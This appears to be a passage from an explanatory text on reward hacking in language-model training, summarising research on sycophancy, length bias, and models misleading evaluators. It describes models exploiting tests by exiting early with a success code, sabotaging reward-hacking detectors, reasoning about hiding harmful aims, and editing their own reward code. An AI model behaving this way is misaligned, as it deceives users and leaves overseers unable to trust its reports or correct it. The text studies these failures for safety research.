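Most errors that training amplifies are ordinary ones that many judges share. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 62% of the time, a reward model scores it about 0.5 higher, and training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 148. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward during training. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model, so the better ratings came largely from a property that nobody had intended to teach.

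The policy is pushed toward agreeing with the user in the same way, since judges who cannot check a fact can still tell which answer is pleasant to read. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing human comparisons and found that matching the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The researchers also examined the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. When a user held a misconception, the model scored a well-written answer that agreed with it above a plain correction 95% of the time. A fuller correction usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher almost half the time.

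Training can also teach a policy to convince its evaluators without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people only a few minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After training on human feedback, the models were more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. Some models had learned to cite invented evidence, or to write programs that were hard to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests. Nobody had asked for deception, but getting evaluators to accept a wrong answer, such as the dangerous dose that hurried labellers overlook, raises its reward from nothing to that of a right answer.

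A policy can lose variety even when every judgement it is trained on is correct. Suppose the reference policy opens its stories in 20 ways, equally often, and one opening scores 0.5 higher than the rest. At $\beta=0.1$ the best policy uses that opening 89% of the time. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar result in creative writing. They trained policies on the verdicts of language-model judges, which compared two stories at a time and so could not detect an opening repeated across many others. In one setting, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the point where its rating was highest.

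### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many people encountered these tendencies after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations may have strengthened the effect for some users.

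Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, so that approval was poor evidence that the model was good. The testers' unease was more informative because the model had not been trained to satisfy them.

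OpenAI did not publish an experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs data, so its explanation is an informed judgement. The case does show that adding a second reward can do harm by changing the balance between the two, even if the first is as good as before.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy does not measure how fast a policy can learn. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the responses it writes. A reward model could rank every response correctly but give all the likely ones scores between 0.50 and 0.51. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by only 1.1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not fully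 help if most of the score range is taken up by responses that the policy almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean the spread of scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that as this variance shrinks, with other quantities fixed, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's.

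To test this, they treated ArmoRM, a reward model, as the true reward, built several proxies and put all the scores on a common scale. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted to the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
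| Proxy fitted to a 75–25 mixture | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy fitted to other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the gaps compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward trained the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Variance thus affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether those changes improve its answers. Developers often train for only a few passes, so a reward model can look best because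 it trains the policy fastest.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. A judge that agreed with their reference evaluator on 79.2% of story pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but the quick judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Reward variance does not directly explain this, because these judges only name a winner. The reference evaluator was also a model that answers at once, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, the policies trained by quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

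### Checks that accept anything that passes

Unlike a learned score, a hand-written check that gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing applies the same multiplier to every passing response. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds of passing rise by a factor of 22,026, but the best policy keeps the passing responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. Among responses that pass, the check therefore does not make elegant programs more likely relative to ugly ones, or honest solutions more likely relative to tricks.

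Those proportions can heavily favor exploits on hard problems. Suppose a policy solves a programming task honestly once in 100,000 attempts and passes by exploiting the tests once in 1,000. Exploits then make up 99% of the passing responses. After training to the optimum, the policy passes 96% of the time, and almost all of those passes are exploits. Making the tests harder to satisfy honestly, without closing the loophole, would raise the share of exploits further.

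The same thing happens when developers train a judge on whether it names the right winner. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a judge chooses between only two verdicts, so it can often be right for bad reasons. They compared the judges' explanations with those of human annotators. The explanations were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a smaller judge's. In mathematics, where a guess rarely hits the right number, correct answers seldom came with invalid reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the explanations, so the exact rates are uncertain. An extra reward for making the same main points as a human annotator improved both the explanations and the verdicts. This narrows what earns a high reward, but it requires developers to collect written explanations from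 people.

### From gaming tests to wider misbehaviour

Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) that learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a policy to misbehave in other situations too. They first taught a pretrained model about possible exploits, through invented documents or instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training that were vulnerable to those exploits. One exploit ends the program with a success code before any test can run.

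The model learned to exploit the tests, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half its responses about hiding harmful aims behind a cooperative answer. When asked to write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as those of a normal model. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent with tools.

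The researchers found that preventing the exploits worked, and so did more varied safety training. More surprisingly, it also helped to change a line in the training instructions so that exploiting the tests counted as acceptable. The model still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The researchers think pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing what the model treats as cheating also strengthens the rest. On this account, permission helps because the model no longer treats the exploits as cheating.

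This method, called inoculation prompting, has limits. Anthropic found in separate experiments that the prompts that elicit a behaviour most strongly do not reliably inoculate best against it, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used training prompts that either permitted exploits or asked for them, on the grounds that exploits help developers find weak tests. It also trained the model on synthetic documents meant to change its beliefs, but reports that they did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such misbehaviour until some feature of the context triggers it, so a model that does well on a standard test could still misbehave elsewhere.

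The Anthropic study shows that the spread can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where the exploits would work.

### Does the trained model seek reward?

Training reinforces whatever scored well among the responses the policy happened to sample, which follows from the update rule. Describing all these policies as wanting reward makes it easy to confuse this with a separate claim, that the finished model has reward as its goal and would pursue it by new means if it could.

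Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the first claim does not imply the second. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, and the model need not receive it or represent it. The adjustment strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded act. If a model earns reward by sorting lists correctly, training strengthens its computations about lists. A model that has never seized control of its own reward has never had that behaviour reinforced, and if it has other goals, it has a reason not to seize control, because the new rewards would change those goals. Turner does not rule out that a model could come to value reward, but argues that being trained on a reward is not enough to show that it does.

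The strongest reply accepts this mechanism and applies it to more capable models. Ajeya Cotra makes a version of this reply in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A language model has read about how developers train and grade such systems. Over thousands of tasks with different criteria, finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it works nearly everywhere, and it scores higher than doing the task honestly wherever graders make mistakes. If the model sometimes samples this strategy, training will reinforce it as Turner describes, producing something close to a model that seeks reward.

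The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that progressed from easily discovered forms of gaming, such as echoing a user's political views, to more serious ones, such as altering a checklist. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. The models altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although training had never rewarded them for doing so. This is consistent with the view that models can learn to pursue reward itself, but the behaviour was very rare even after a curriculum designed to produce it, and a general habit of tampering would explain it equally well.

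The inoculation result favours Turner's account of the mechanism. The model received the same reward for the same exploits with and without the changed line, and performed them about equally often, yet it behaved very differently elsewhere. The reward alone did not determine what the model learned to pursue. Developers therefore cannot infer a model's goals from its reward function, and for the same reason they cannot use Turner's argument to rule out reward-seeking. A more direct test would be to tell a model that its grader will reward something its instructions forbid, and see whether it follows the grader or the instructions in situations unlike those in training.

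### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only stopped the policy sooner, as ending training early would have, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. Stopping sooner helps if the gold score is about to fall, but gives up further improvement if it is still rising. In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak rating by the reference evaluator from under 400 to over 1,100, on a scale where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. In those runs, the stronger penalty mostly prevented improvement. A good penalty strength therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is and how long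 training lasts, and developers can find it only by measuring quality with something other than the reward.

Ensembles of reward models address the errors themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating how uncertain a reward model is, often by training several and comparing them. If four of five reward models score a strange response 0 and the fifth scores it 1, taking the lowest score removes the response's advantage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such rules in the design with a gold model. They almost eliminated the decline in the gold model's score with best-of-n sampling and reduced it with reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. But if all five models learned from the same labellers that length is good, all five will overrate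 a long answer, and the lowest score will still be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) write in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

New comparisons can correct an error that every model in the ensemble shares, because labellers see what the policy has begun to write. Once the overrated kind of response makes up 69% of the policy's output instead of 0.01%, they will see it constantly. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b'd\log k$ to the gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and the extra rounds do not reduce the losses from independent noise.

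New labels help only with errors labellers can see. Someone who overlooked a dangerous dose in the first round will probably overlook it in the second, and by then the policy may be better at making it look safe. The GPT-4o update used plentiful, fresh thumbs-up data from the model's real users, but OpenAI said the data probably made the model worse.
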